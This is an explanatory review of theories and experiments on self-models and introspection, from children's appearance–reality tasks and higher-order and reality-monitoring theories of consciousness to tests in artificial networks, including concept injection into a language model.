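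Children also do better when they can answer by acting. In 2000, Felicity Sapp, Kang Lee and Darwin Muir asked three-year-olds for something to wipe up a spill, or for something that looked like a rock to use in a photograph. The children usually handed over the right object, although many had failed the spoken questions. In 2012, Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello found that three-year-olds could pick out the right object when a deceptive one lay beside an ordinary one, but struggled when they had to consider both the appearance and the identity of a single object. So the original task probably underestimated three-year-olds, but they still seem to have some difficulty thinking of one thing in two ways.

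### Predicting one's own thoughts

A child might also develop a model of its own thinking without being taught. Byrnes (2024), in *Intuitive Self-Models*, argues that such a model is a by-product of learning to predict. The work is a series of eight online forum posts that presents a theory without new experiments, and no journal has peer-reviewed it.

Byrnes starts from the idea that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns generative models that predict what will happen next. If a learner only watched the world, the presence of cars or related things could explain all its thoughts of cars. But people also think of cars because they want to go for a drive or are worried about a repair. To predict when such thoughts will occur, the learner has to model something about itself.

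A learner also needs a model of its own thinking to predict what it will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks about pencils 10% of the time, and reaches for a pencil in 30% of those moments and 1% of others. If it ignored its own thoughts, it would always predict a 3.9% chance of reaching for one. By taking them into account, it could predict 30% when it was thinking about pencils and 1% when it wasn't. This benefit doesn't guarantee that it will learn a good model, and Byrnes points out that no learner could predict itself perfectly.

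Byrnes separates two questions that people often confuse, whether an experience is real and whether it is veridical. In a well-known animation, a dancer's silhouette seems to spin clockwise to some people and anticlockwise to others. Someone who honestly reports seeing her turn clockwise really does have that experience, but it isn't veridical, because the screen contains only changing flat shapes. Similarly, a person who hears a voice behind them when nobody is there really hears it, but they are wrong if they believe that a microphone at that spot would pick it up. Byrnes thinks that everyone's model of their own mind contains inaccuracies like these, and that most people trust it too much.

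He considers *awareness* one of the more accurate parts of the model. The cortex can't do everything at once. A person can hum a tune while reading a contract, but can't read two unrelated contracts at the same moment. In Byrnes's account, people represent this limit by imagining awareness as a container that holds whatever they are thinking about. "There is an apple" is a thought about the world, and "an apple is on my mind" is a thought about what the cortex is doing. (His account resembles attention schema theory, a theory of consciousness that he credits as an influence.)

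People's models of their own thinking are less accurate over very short times. Someone who hears the word "smile" can't identify it from the first sound, but may later remember that sound as the beginning of "smile". The brain has one history of what it was processing at each moment and another of how it later interpreted those moments. People's model of a single stream of consciousness combines the two. One reader of the series disputed the example, saying that when he listened closely, he didn't remember recognising the word from its first sound.

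Byrnes is most critical of the *Active Self*, his term for the inner agent that seems to make decisions and cause deliberate actions. He traces it to the way people model animals. A person can learn to predict how a rock will behave in their hand, but a live mouse keeps surprising them, and they come to treat this unpredictability as a force inside the mouse that makes it act. They can often predict that the mouse will end up at the cheese, even if they can't predict its route, so they say it wants the cheese. People's own thoughts are also hard to predict in detail but tend towards certain results, so they imagine an agent inside themselves that wants those results.

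| Part of the self-model | What it represents, according to Byrnes | Is it veridical? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness as a container | The limited capacity of the cortex | Mostly |
| Memory as an archive of what was in awareness | Stored traces of earlier activity in the cortex | Mostly |
| A single stream of consciousness | What the brain processed and how it later interpreted it | Over seconds, but not fractions of a second |
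| An Active Self that causes decisions | Nothing that matches its main features | No |

He accepts that people make plans and carry them out, but rejects the idea of an inner agent whose choices have no causes. As evidence, he notes that some experienced meditators say their sense of such an agent has disappeared, although they still report being aware. He also cites claims that people in other cultures have located the self in the chest or abdomen rather than the head. These observations suggest that the sense of an Active Self can vary, but they rely on self-reports, and an agent could exist even if some people stopped noticing it.

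Byrnes's theory could explain the swapped photographs. It holds that a deliberate action often begins with a thought about oneself doing it, such as "I'm going to stand up". People learn this sequence and then sometimes infer it when it didn't happen, just as someone who sees a friend's head above a hill assumes there is a body below it. A volunteer holding a photograph has usually chosen it, so "I chose this one" is a reasonable inference. This is close to Carruthers's view, except that Byrnes relies on a general ability to learn rather than a special faculty for understanding minds.

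Another reader questioned whether the thought helps to cause the action. Experiments since the 1980s, beginning with Benjamin Libet's, have found that the brain activity preceding a movement starts before people report intending to move. Byrnes replied that a thought begins as weak activity and strengthens over a fraction of a second before the person notices it. His theory is therefore consistent with these results, but it is also harder to test, because an intention could begin before anyone can report it.

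A more basic objection is that the series doesn't fully explain why people say they are conscious. The reader who raised it thought a complete account of what people say would be enough, even without an explanation of experience itself, but that the series gives only the broad outline of one. For example, the reader thought it doesn't explain why people claim to see a continuous picture of the world rather than just know where things are. Byrnes answered that different parts of the cortex handle visual detail and the vague sense that something is there, so people have good reason to describe them differently. He added that the picture is less complete than it seems, as change blindness shows. The reader agreed that such an explanation might work but said most of the difficult details were still missing.

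Byrnes says he set out to explain only people's reports of experience, and he leaves experience itself to philosophers. He suspects that some of the remaining puzzle comes from how concepts work. Even after someone has listed every property of a carrot, it can still seem like an open question whether it is really a carrot. The reader replied that a list can leave out the property that matters. A perfect plastic carrot might look and taste right, but it isn't a plant, because it won't grow. Byrnes says he still finds the problem of experience confusing.

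### Detecting an introspective error

To measure how accurate these self-models are, researchers need a way to tell when someone is wrong about their own mind. In the stocking study, they could compare people's explanations with the pattern of their choices. A claim about what an experience is like is much harder to check, because nobody else can observe the experience.

In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam (2025) distinguishes mistakes about an experience from mistakes in reporting it. Averaging over many trials corrects for occasional reporting mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. It doesn't help when people consistently use words differently, so that one says "a brief glimpse" where another would say "nothing", or when a person is consistently wrong about the experience itself.

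Behaviour and brain activity provide other evidence, but sceptics object to using it for two reasons. First, scientists trust such measures only because they agree with what people report, so it seems odd to use them to overrule the reports. Second, when the measures and the reports disagree, the choice between them may be arbitrary. For example, people with blindsight, such as GY, can locate things they say they don't see. Some researchers conclude that these people perceive without awareness, while others conclude that they have weak experiences they fail to acknowledge.

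Mckilliam answers with an analogy to temperature. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot or cold things felt. The best explanation of this agreement was that temperature affects both the skin and the fluid in the thermometer. Suppose two buckets of water feel different to someone, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. If nobody can find a fault in the thermometer, the best explanation is that the person's sense of temperature is wrong, even though people originally relied on that sense to judge thermometers.

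He applies the same reasoning to mental imagery. People with *aphantasia* say that they have no visual images when they try to imagine something. On a standard questionnaire about the vividness of imagery, with a maximum score of 80, they typically score below 20. Mckilliam describes three physical measures that tend to agree with these reports:

- If each eye sees a different pattern, people see the two patterns alternately. Imagining one beforehand usually makes it more likely to appear first, but this effect is almost absent in people with aphantasia.
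- Frightening stories increase the skin's electrical conductance less in people with aphantasia than in others, although frightening pictures affect both groups similarly.
- People's pupils usually respond to the brightness of things they imagine. In people with aphantasia, they respond normally to things they see but not noticeably to things they imagine.

The evidence isn't all consistent. In another study, people with low imagery scores, like other people, took longer to compare two objects when they had to mentally rotate one of them further. But the cut-off for that group was a score of 32, so some may still have had weak imagery.

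Suppose that someone reports vivid images but shows none of the three effects. If the researchers can't find a fault in their tests, Mckilliam thinks they should eventually conclude that the person is wrong. Some invented numbers show how the evidence could add up. Suppose that 97% of people who report imagery really have it. Each test gives a negative result in 20% of people with imagery and in 90% of people without it. After one negative test, the probability that the person has no imagery is:

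(0.03 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.2) ≈ 0.12

After three negative tests, the probability rises to about 74%, assuming that the tests fail independently. If some people with vivid imagery have weak bodily responses, several tests could fail for the same reason, and the conclusion would be much less certain.

The reasoning that lets MetaCOG learn its error rates also helps with the first sceptical objection, though Mckilliam doesn't make this argument. Suppose researchers have one yes-or-no report and two yes-or-no physical tests for each person. The seven unknowns are the share of people who have imagery and two error rates for each of the three measures. The measures can produce eight combinations of results, whose frequencies must add up to one, so they provide seven independent equations. If the errors are independent, this is usually enough to estimate every error rate, including those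 of the reports, without assuming any measure is perfect. Researchers would still have to assume that reports are right more often than wrong, or they couldn't tell which group has the imagery.

It is harder to show that someone who reports having no images is wrong. If such a person shows all three physical effects, they may have imagery that they fail to notice. Or they may be right, and *unconscious imagery* may produce the effects. The second possibility has some support from an experiment in which trying not to imagine a red apple influenced what people saw next, just as imagining it did.

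Mckilliam argues that unconscious imagery would put such people in a third group, separate from people with conscious imagery and people with none. Researchers could look for other differences in thinking or brain activity that mark out this group. If they found such a group and the person belonged to it, they should accept the person's report. If a thorough search found no such group, they should conclude that the person was mistaken. A sceptic could still say that the difference exists but nobody has measured it yet, though this reply would become weaker the longer a good search found nothing.

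## Theories that tie consciousness to self-monitoring

The idea of unconscious imagery assumes that a brain can represent something without the person experiencing it. Research on perception provides better evidence for this, such as GY's blindsight. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues made words invisible to volunteers by quickly following each one with another pattern, yet tests and brain scans showed that the volunteers' brains had processed the words' meanings. A theory of perceptual consciousness has to explain why people experience some perceptual states and not others.

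According to *higher-order theories*, a person experiences a perceptual state only if their brain also represents that they are in it. Michel writes in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that someone who is totally unaware of perceiving an apple doesn't consciously perceive it. This higher-order representation doesn't have to be a deliberate thought. In most of the theories below, it comes from automatic self-monitoring.

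Rival theories give self-monitoring a smaller role. In *global workspace theory*, a perceptual state becomes conscious when many systems, such as memory, planning and speech, can use it. In *local theories*, the right kind of activity in the sensory areas is enough to make the state conscious. A person may then reflect on the experience, but the reflection doesn't produce it.

### Awareness as a judgement that something is there

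Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes that when people are asked whether they saw anything, they make an inference about their own perceptual system. He models this inference with three levels. The sensory data, X, are at the bottom. The perceptual content, W, is above them and might be an apple, an orange or nothing. The *awareness state*, A, is at the top and represents only whether there is any content, on a scale from absent to present.

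Run forwards, the model goes from "present" to some particular content, and from that content to sensory data. To run it backwards and decide between present and absent, an observer adds up the support from every possible content:

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ P(W | A) P(X | W)

Fleming simulated an observer with two features, one that responds to stripes tilted left and one to stripes tilted right. The table applies the formula to four samples, using the settings from one of his simulations. Each feature has an average activity of 0.5, which rises to 1.5 when its stripes appear, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

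| Left feature | Right feature | Probability that stripes are present | Probability of a left tilt, if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 1.2 | −1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 80% | 95% |

In the second row, the observer would say it saw nothing. But if it had to guess the tilt, it would have good reason to choose left, much as GY could locate things he said he didn't see. In the third row, it would report seeing something without knowing which way it tilted.

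Fleming also uses the model to explain *ignition*, a surge of activity across the brain's frontal and parietal regions that scans show when people report seeing a word. The surge is out of proportion to the strength of the stimulus. Workspace theorists interpret it as the brain broadcasting the word to its other systems. Fleming thinks it may reflect how much the brain has to change its beliefs, because "present" covers vastly more perceptual states than "absent". Seeing a circle is very different from seeing a square, but not seeing a circle is much like not seeing a square.

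He measures a change in belief by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities after the data with those before:

D = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that something will appear, and that it is equally likely to be any of eight things, one of which is an apple. Each thing then has a prior probability of 1/16. An observer who becomes certain that it is an apple changes its beliefs about the content by log₂ 16, or 4 bits, while one who becomes certain that there is nothing changes them by only 1 bit. In the awareness state, either conclusion raises a probability from 50% to 100%, a change of 1 bit.

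Fleming simulated a longer gap between a stimulus and its mask by making the data less noisy. The model output "seen" more often, and the average change in its beliefs about the content became much larger for "seen" than for "unseen". The changes in the awareness state stayed about equal for the two responses.

This result depends on the priors rather than on the extra level. A model that had no awareness state and treated "nothing" as one more content, with a prior of 50%, would produce the same 4 bits for an apple and 1 bit for an empty screen. The simulated ignition is therefore no evidence that the brain has a separate awareness state. The priors can also reverse the effect. If the observer is 99% sure that one of the eight things will appear, an apple changes its beliefs by about 3 bits and an empty screen by 6.6. An unexpected absence should then produce the larger response, which experimenters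 could check.

The top level should respond as strongly to absence as to presence, whereas workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex will stay quiet when someone sees nothing. Merten and Nieder (2012) trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared. The monkeys learned which response to make only after the shape had gone, so they couldn't prepare a movement in advance. One group of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked decisions that a shape was present, and another tracked decisions that it was absent, with similar timing and strength. This fits Fleming's model, but the neurons may have represented a decision without producing an experience.

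It is also unclear whether the awareness state is about the mind. In the equations, "present" could just mean that something is on the screen, which is a fact about the world. The model becomes clearly second-order in an extension that Fleming suggests, where the awareness state also reflects how well the person expects to see. He imagines someone in a dark room who is told that there may have been a faint flash. Even if their visual areas were in the same state with their eyes open or shut, with shut eyes they could be sure that they hadn't seen a flash, though not that there hadn't been one.

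Fleming thinks a brain would have to learn a model of perceptual contents before it could abstract a general state of presence from them. This might take a long time in development, and perhaps few kinds of mind can do it. He doesn't explain how the learning would work.

### A monitor between perception and belief

In Fleming's model, the second-order level assesses how strong a perceptual signal is. Peters and Azimi Asrari explain that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's *perceptual reality monitoring* theory adds a judgement about whether the signal came from the world or from the brain itself.

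Michel, who defends the theory, gives three reasons why a brain would need such a monitor. Neurons that represent faces sometimes fire as strongly by chance as they do when there is a face. When a person holds several objects in memory, their visual areas keep carrying information about those objects after they are gone. And expecting something can activate its representation before it appears. The person should not believe that the thing is in front of them in any of these cases.

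The monitor's main cue is probably how far a signal stands out from the usual noise:

relative strength = (current activity − average noise) / spread of the noise

Suppose a group of neurons fires 30 times a second. If the group averages 10 times a second when nothing is there, with a standard deviation of 5, this signal is 4 standard deviations above average. If it averages 25 with the same standard deviation, the signal is only 1 above and could easily be chance. The monitor therefore needs a model of the brain's noise. Michel thinks the monitor relies on assumptions about the noise because it could hardly measure it everywhere. The monitor may also use cues that people seem to use to recognize imagery, such as whether the signal changes with the person's intentions.

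Michel compares the monitor's output to a *pointer* in a computer program, which gives the address of some information without copying it. The output would mean something like "the signal at address 101 reflects the world as it is right now". The systems that form beliefs can then go to that address and find a representation of a red dot. According to the theory, the person consciously sees the dot when the monitor sends those systems such a pointer. If no pointer arrives, the brain still represents the dot but the person doesn't experience it.

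This would explain why illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure persist. The monitor works automatically, without using what the person knows, so its output still inclines the person to believe the illusion even when they have good reason not to. The theory can also describe a patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome. The monitor classes the stranger in the armchair as real, but the patient rejects that judgement because of their other beliefs. If so, the patient should still feel some pull towards believing that the stranger is real, which would be hard to measure.

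The theory alone doesn't explain what an experience is like, because a monitor could pass red and green signals in the same way. Michel therefore combines it with *quality space theory*, which the philosopher David Rosenthal developed. In Rosenthal's theory, red and green look different because people can tell them apart, whereas most people would say they can tell them apart because they look different. Each colour has a place in a space where the colours a person finds harder to tell apart are closer together, so red is near pink and far from green.

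The two theories fit together because a monitor that compares signals with noise also tracks how distinguishable the signals are. Michel describes a robot whose red and blue sensors give almost identical signals. Its monitor would use the same address for both, and the robot might say that red and blue surfaces look the same to it even after learning that they differ. *In Consciousness We Trust*, Phillips and Brown's review of Lau's 2022 book of the same name, points out a difficulty with smell. Visual areas represent similar things in neighbouring places, so similar addresses could stand for similar experiences, but the areas for smell lack this neat layout.

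Lau and Michel explain blindsight as a failure to update the monitor. After damage to the first visual area, both signals and noise become weaker. If the monitor is still set for the old level of noise, it will class real signals as noise. Suppose noise averaged 10 units and signals 16 before the damage, and the monitor classed anything above 13 as a signal. After the damage, noise averages 4 and signals 7, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A person who has to choose which of two places contains something can compare them and be right 86% of the time. But only about one signal in 700 will exceed the old threshold, so the person will nearly always say they saw nothing.

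Phillips and Brown object that Lau accepts two studies of GY as evidence of unconscious perception. They say GY may have had weak experiences that he didn't acknowledge, a problem Lau recognises in many other studies. The invented example is ambiguous in the same way, since the threshold of 13 could determine what the person experiences or only what they are willing to report.

Other results suggest that the brain misjudges its own noise. When visual neurons are more excitable than usual just before a trial, people report seeing more things that aren't there. They also rate real things as more visible without judging them more accurately. Rahnev and colleagues (2012) added noise to the visual cortex with magnetic pulses and found that people became less accurate but more confident. A monitor calibrated to a normal level of noise would make both mistakes.

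It should also be possible to make a real thing disappear by giving it the marks of an artifact. Researchers have attached a tiny projector to a contact lens, so that the picture moves with the eye, as a flaw in the eye would, and the picture usually fades from view. Michel cites a review concluding that ordinary adaptation, in which neurons respond less to an unchanging input, can't fully explain the fading. However, the stripes that the brain fills in at the blind spot also come from a place that moves with the eye, yet people see and trust them. Perhaps the monitor accepts them because they continue a pattern that stays still in the world, but then its rule must be more complicated than discarding whatever moves with the eye.

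Imagery creates a more serious problem for the theory. People experience an imagined apple while knowing that it isn't there. If a representation becomes conscious only when the monitor classifies it as real, imagery should be unconscious. Lau suggests that the monitor can attach other labels, such as "memory" or "imagination". This accounts for imagery, but it means that experience no longer depends on the monitor classifying a signal as a reliable sign of the world. Phillips and Brown also ask whether a single decision would assign all these labels or several monitors would each make a separate decision.

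Michel and Fleming suggest instead that the monitor first classifies a mental image as real, to a degree that depends on its vividness, and that other information then corrects this classification. This fits the finding that imagery and faint percepts add together. But Dijkstra and Fleming's volunteers usually reported some imagery without taking it for real stripes. Either the monitor briefly classified these images as real before the correction, or it can make an image conscious without classifying it as real. The volunteers gave their reports after both the classification and any correction would have finished, so the reports can't show which explanation is right.

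### Why a monitor might have evolved

Fleming and Michel's suggestion about imagery is part of a larger proposal about what conscious vision is for. They begin with evidence that conscious vision is slow. In one experiment, volunteers watched a moving stream of paired vertical bars, in which the first pair was slightly out of line. They could usually say which way it was offset. But if a pair with the opposite offset appeared up to 450 milliseconds later, their answers fell to chance, as if the two offsets had cancelled out. Fleming and Michel conclude that the first offset hadn't yet become conscious when the second arrived. On this view, unconscious vision must guide faster reactions, such as eye movements towards a picture of an animal, which can begin in under 150 milliseconds.

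Slow vision is useful only to an animal that can see far enough ahead. Water scatters and absorbs light, so Fleming and Michel argue that a fish often sees a predator only when it is very close. If a predator approaches at 5 metres a second and comes into view at 2 metres, its prey has 0.4 seconds to react. On land, a predator moving at the same speed might come into view at 200 metres, giving the prey 40 seconds to compare escape routes. Fleming and Michel therefore suggest that conscious vision evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, about 400 million years ago.

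An animal that plans in this way needs the monitor to separate simulation from perception, so that it does not flee from a dog it has only imagined jumping over a fence. It also has to decide when it has looked for long enough, and the monitor could stop the search once a signal was reliable enough. Suppose each 100 milliseconds of looking doubles the odds in favour of "predator". Starting from even odds, an animal that wanted odds of 16 to 1 would look for 400 milliseconds. In better light, where the odds quadrupled every 100 milliseconds, it would need only 200.

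Some evidence suggests that confidence controls how long people look. Desender and colleagues (2018) gave people two versions of a visual task. People did equally well on both but felt less sure in one, and they asked for a second look more often in that version. This supports a link between self-monitoring and the search for evidence, but leaves open whether the same monitoring makes vision conscious.

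The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 34 commentaries on the proposal in June 2026. Some of them questioned the evidence about speed. Fleming and Michel had used an experiment in which a dot appeared on the left and then, a tenth of a second later, on the right, seeming to move across. People took equally long to press a button whether they were responding to the dot passing the middle or reaching the end. Fleming and Michel took this as a sign that the whole movement became conscious at once, after a delay. Turner and colleagues reply that equal times would also be expected if perception were faster, keeping up with the incoming data and revising its account of the recent past as new data arrived. People could then have seen the first offset in the stream of bars and lost it when their brains revised that account.

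Other commentators thought fish could use slow vision. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that the things that matter to fish are far enough away to give them more than 450 milliseconds to respond. A predator approaching at 5 metres a second covers 2.25 metres in that time, so the disagreement is largely about the distances at which fish detect things. Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, add that escaping is only a small part of what animals do. A fish also looks for shelter, moves between feeding places and deals with other fish, and it could use slow vision for all of these.

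Browning and Veit also object to the focus on vision. Many aquatic animals can hear, detect chemicals, or sense electric fields or movements in the water, often at longer range than they can see. If sensing at long range favours planning and planning requires a monitor, such animals could have needed one long before any vertebrate lived on land. Fleming and Michel limited their claim to vision and allowed for exceptions such as fish on coral reefs. But if other senses can support the same kind of monitoring, the move to land is weak evidence of when consciousness began.

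Megan Peters questions the monitor's decision rule. Fleming and Michel seem to assume that the monitor waits and then accepts a single interpretation as real. Peters argues that it may follow a different rule, which could go unnoticed because the brain expects the world to stay the same. For example, if the evidence favours one interpretation by 60% to 40%, a monitor could accept only the first or accept each in turn. Given that expectation, a person might report one steady scene under both rules. The rules could still affect learning differently, since a brain that accepts only the leading interpretation may learn from it as if it were certain.

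In their response, Fleming and Michel discuss other senses and aquatic animals but maintain that the range of an animal's vision puts useful limits on theories of consciousness. Even if they are wrong about fish, the two functions they propose are plausible, because an animal could need to separate simulation from perception, and to know when to stop looking, wherever it lived.

### Learning to be conscious

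The psychologist Axel Cleeremans thinks that each brain has to learn to be conscious, even if evolution provides it with the means to monitor itself. He calls this the *radical plasticity thesis*. In a paper with Bert Timmermans and others, he distinguishes sensitivity from awareness. A thermostat responds to temperature and a Venus flytrap responds to movement on its leaves, but neither knows that it is responding. A brain can likewise contain knowledge that affects what it does but isn't available to the rest of the system.

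On this account, the brain makes such knowledge available by learning to *redescribe* its own states. It learns to predict the effects of its activity on itself, on the world and on other people, and so forms second-order representations of how it holds its first-order ones. Redescription is itself unconscious, so the theory doesn't need a further observer to watch the second-order states. The redescriptions also depend on each person's history, which would help explain why people experience the same scene differently.

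Timmermans and colleagues use this idea to criticise accounts based on signal detection theory, including Lau's early work. Those accounts describe a brain that applies a criterion to its own signals but don't explain where the criterion comes from. The betting networks were an attempt to show how a second system could learn one.

The networks show that the redescription is possible, but not that it produces experience. The second network turns inputs into outputs just as the first does, except that its inputs come from the first network. By the thermostat argument, it is merely sensitive to the first network's states. Supporters of the thesis must therefore explain how sensitivity to one's own states differs from sensitivity to temperature. They might point to the richness of the three kinds of prediction, but they would need to say how much richness is enough.

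### A simplified model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano asks instead why people claim to be aware of things. He points out that a brain with information about an apple can report the apple. But to answer whether it is *aware* of the apple, the brain also needs a representation of awareness, because its information about the apple contains nothing about awareness.

Graziano proposes that this representation is a model of attention, called the *attention schema*. It helps the brain control attention, just as a simplified model of the body helps it control movement. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, explains that the schema leaves out most of the detail, such as neurons and how signals compete, because controlling attention doesn't require it. When people consult the schema, they find only that they somehow have hold of the apple, and they conclude that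 awareness is something special that a physical process couldn't explain.

Much of this theory's explanation depends on the self-model being inaccurate. An attention schema can guide attention well while giving a false picture of what attention is, whereas a monitor that misjudged its own noise would make mistakes about the world. Fleming gives a model of attention a smaller role. In his account, knowing where they are attending helps people judge how well they could have seen something, and so whether they did see it, but awareness doesn't consist of this knowledge.

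One prediction of Graziano's theory can be tested, at least in principle. People sometimes attend to something without being aware of it. If the theory is right, the schema has then failed to represent that attention, so people should be worse at controlling it than when they are aware. Such a result would support the claim that the brain uses a model of attention, but it would not show that the model explains experience in addition to what people say about it. Some supporters reply that there is nothing further to explain, because the special inner quality that people describe is an illusion produced by the schema. Critics would say that this leaves out what a theory of consciousness should explain.

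### From "judged reliable" to "experienced"

The philosopher Ned Block argues that experience "overflows" what people can think about or report. His argument is a good test of whether experience depends on a second-order state. He draws on experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. Volunteers saw a grid of 12 letters for a twentieth of a second and could then name only about four. But when a tone signaled which row of four to report, just after the letters had disappeared, they could name about three of the letters in that row. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so about nine of the 12 letters must still have been available.

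The letters might have been available but not conscious until the tone directed attention to them. In experiments by Claire Sergent and colleagues, people judged a faint pattern better and were more likely to say they had seen it when their attention was drawn to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it had vanished. So attention directed to a stimulus after it has gone may sometimes determine whether it becomes conscious.

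Monitoring theories can also accept Block's conclusion. An automatic monitor might class all 12 letters as real even though memory can hold only four. Lau takes a similar view of the edge of vision. Phillips and Brown point out that his account allows two interpretations. People might have a sparse experience there and mistake it for a rich one, or their monitor might accept weak signals too readily and give them a rich but often inaccurate experience. Overflow is therefore a bigger problem for workspace theory than for Lau's. To refute Lau's theory, someone would have to find an experience that the monitor had missed, and the person having it could not be expected to report it.

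Misfiring monitors should provide clearer evidence. According to Peters and Azimi Asrari, Lau's theory predicts that if a monitor wrongly classes internal noise as real, the person will have a conscious hallucination. What they would hallucinate is less clear. In Michel's version, the pointer only gives an address, so the content has to come from the sensory signal. If that signal contains almost nothing, the person might have a strong sense that something is there without seeing anything in particular, like the observer in the third row of Fleming's table. If they instead saw a detailed face, the second-order state would have to supply the details, which a pointer can't do. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would first have to find the monitor. They could then trigger it directly while recording activity in the visual areas.

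Infants and animals raise the question of how demanding the monitoring has to be. Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, note that reality monitoring and planning develop fairly late in children, and that some land animals may lack them. If conscious vision required these abilities as psychologists usually test them, young children would see nothing consciously. Defenders can reply that the monitor is automatic and much simpler than the ability to report whether something was real or imagined. But then the evidence from such tests, including many brain studies of reality monitoring, would be less relevant to the monitor.

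Lau places the monitor in the prefrontal cortex and doubts that many animals are conscious. Phillips and Brown ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex cope with sensory noise, which is presumably as great in them as in us. If these animals filter out the noise in some other way, Lau needs to explain why that filter doesn't also produce consciousness. Mazor, in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, warns that claims about other beings' experiences are often untestable. Because such claims also matter morally, he thinks researchers may end up with theories that justify what people already do. A theory that most fish lack conscious vision could easily do this.

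Each of these theories describes a function, and it seems we can always ask whether something could perform that function without experiencing anything. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig raise this objection to Fleming and Michel, arguing that reality monitoring, planning and deciding when to stop looking can all work without consciousness, which might leave consciousness with no effects of its own. MetaCOG, for example, monitors its own percepts, but that alone hardly makes it conscious.

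Michel accepts that consequence more readily than most. He thinks a robot with the right kind of monitor, stubborn tendencies to believe, and its own quality space is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be like. Phillips and Brown find it easy to imagine such a machine with no experience at all. Their being able to imagine it doesn't show that it is possible, though the theory doesn't rule it out. Michel defends the theory by arguing that it explains many facts together, such as why blindsight patients deny seeing, why illusions are so hard to disbelieve, and why people can judge their confidence in what they consciously see.

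Fleming is more cautious and presents his model as an account of how people decide what to report. He treats the idea that awareness itself depends on the same mechanism as a further claim. Lau's account of blindsight shows how hard that claim would be to establish. If a patient's monitor could learn the new level of noise, perhaps through long training with feedback, the patient might begin to say "I can see it". Lau would take this to mean that the experience had returned. But the patient might have had a faint experience all along and only learned to call it seeing.

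## Tests of self-monitoring in artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers can set any internal value to zero or add a pattern of their choosing, then run the same network again on the same input. This lets them switch off self-monitoring while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, or test whether the network detects a pattern they added. Experimenters can't do the equivalent in people, which would mean switching off only a patient's self-monitoring, or putting a known thought into someone's head and asking whether they noticed it.

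### Removing a self-model

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small networks that move around a grid, and then removed their self-models. In the main task, one of two cues appears briefly amid noise, and the network has to go to one of two places to show which cue appeared. On half of the trials, it also outputs its confidence, from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Lower values count as no bet and score nothing.

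The agent stores what it has seen in a workspace of four slots, modelled on global workspace theory. The self-model condenses 89 numbers that describe the agent's memory, its workspace, its uncertainty and the action it is about to choose. It receives no direct input from the grid. The agent's confidence output takes input only from the self-model, while its action output takes input from the workspace. Phua trained the confidence output by supplying the right answers, so this self-model was trained with supervision, unlike MetaCOG's.

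Phua trained 20 agents and tested each one with its self-model intact and with the self-model's output set to zero.

| | Intact | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The agents answered as well as before, but their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values had the same effect. Emptying the workspace while leaving the self-model intact also had this effect, because the self-model then had nothing useful to monitor.

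The main result follows from the wiring. The confidence output has only one input, so when that input is always zero, the output is constant and can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The answers themselves had to remain intact because the actions bypass the self-model. The experiment would have been a real test if the confidence output could also have received input directly from the workspace. Training did have to discover a good summary of the agent's state. The self-model's output varied along only about two independent dimensions, yet it predicted right answers somewhat better than a standard statistical summary did.

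Phua compares the altered agents to people with blindsight, but the agents bet differently. Their confidence stayed at about 0.54, just above the threshold for betting, so they would bet on almost every trial. GY, a person with blindsight, usually bet low when the stimulus was faint.

In another experiment, Phua tested whether a self-model protects an agent from internal noise by adding noise to the workspace of agents with and without one. Agents without a self-model fell from 100% to 75% accuracy when the noise was 4% as large as the normal signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% when the noise was half as large as the signal. But they did equally well with the self-model switched off, so they weren't using it to filter out the noise. Perhaps training a self-model had made the rest of the network more resistant to noise.

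Phua stresses that the agents are not conscious and that the experiments concern only what information is available for reports and actions. Phua considers them useful because a mechanism that fails to produce its predicted effects even in a simple network is unlikely to explain the brain. That standard is sensible, but the main experiment could hardly have counted against higher-order theories because of how the network was wired.

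### Planting a concept in a language model

Phua's agents had a self-model because their designer gave them one. Large language models, networks trained to predict text, have no part designed as a self-model. They readily write about their own thoughts, but they have learned from a huge amount of human writing about thoughts, so what they write is weak evidence that they can monitor themselves.

Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He tested Claude by planting concepts in it, in work that the company first described in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The full account is Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model passes text through many layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called *activations*. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded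 the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern, v, while the model was processing a different text:

new activations = old activations + strength × v

In that text, the researchers told the model that they could plant "thoughts" in it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They didn't mention bread. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the planted thought correctly and reported detecting it before writing the word. Otherwise the model might have inferred the planted thought from its own unprompted writing about bread.

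At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3% would give a d′ of about 1.0, and a lower false-alarm rate would give a higher d′. So the model has some sensitivity to planted concepts and a very strict criterion for reporting them.

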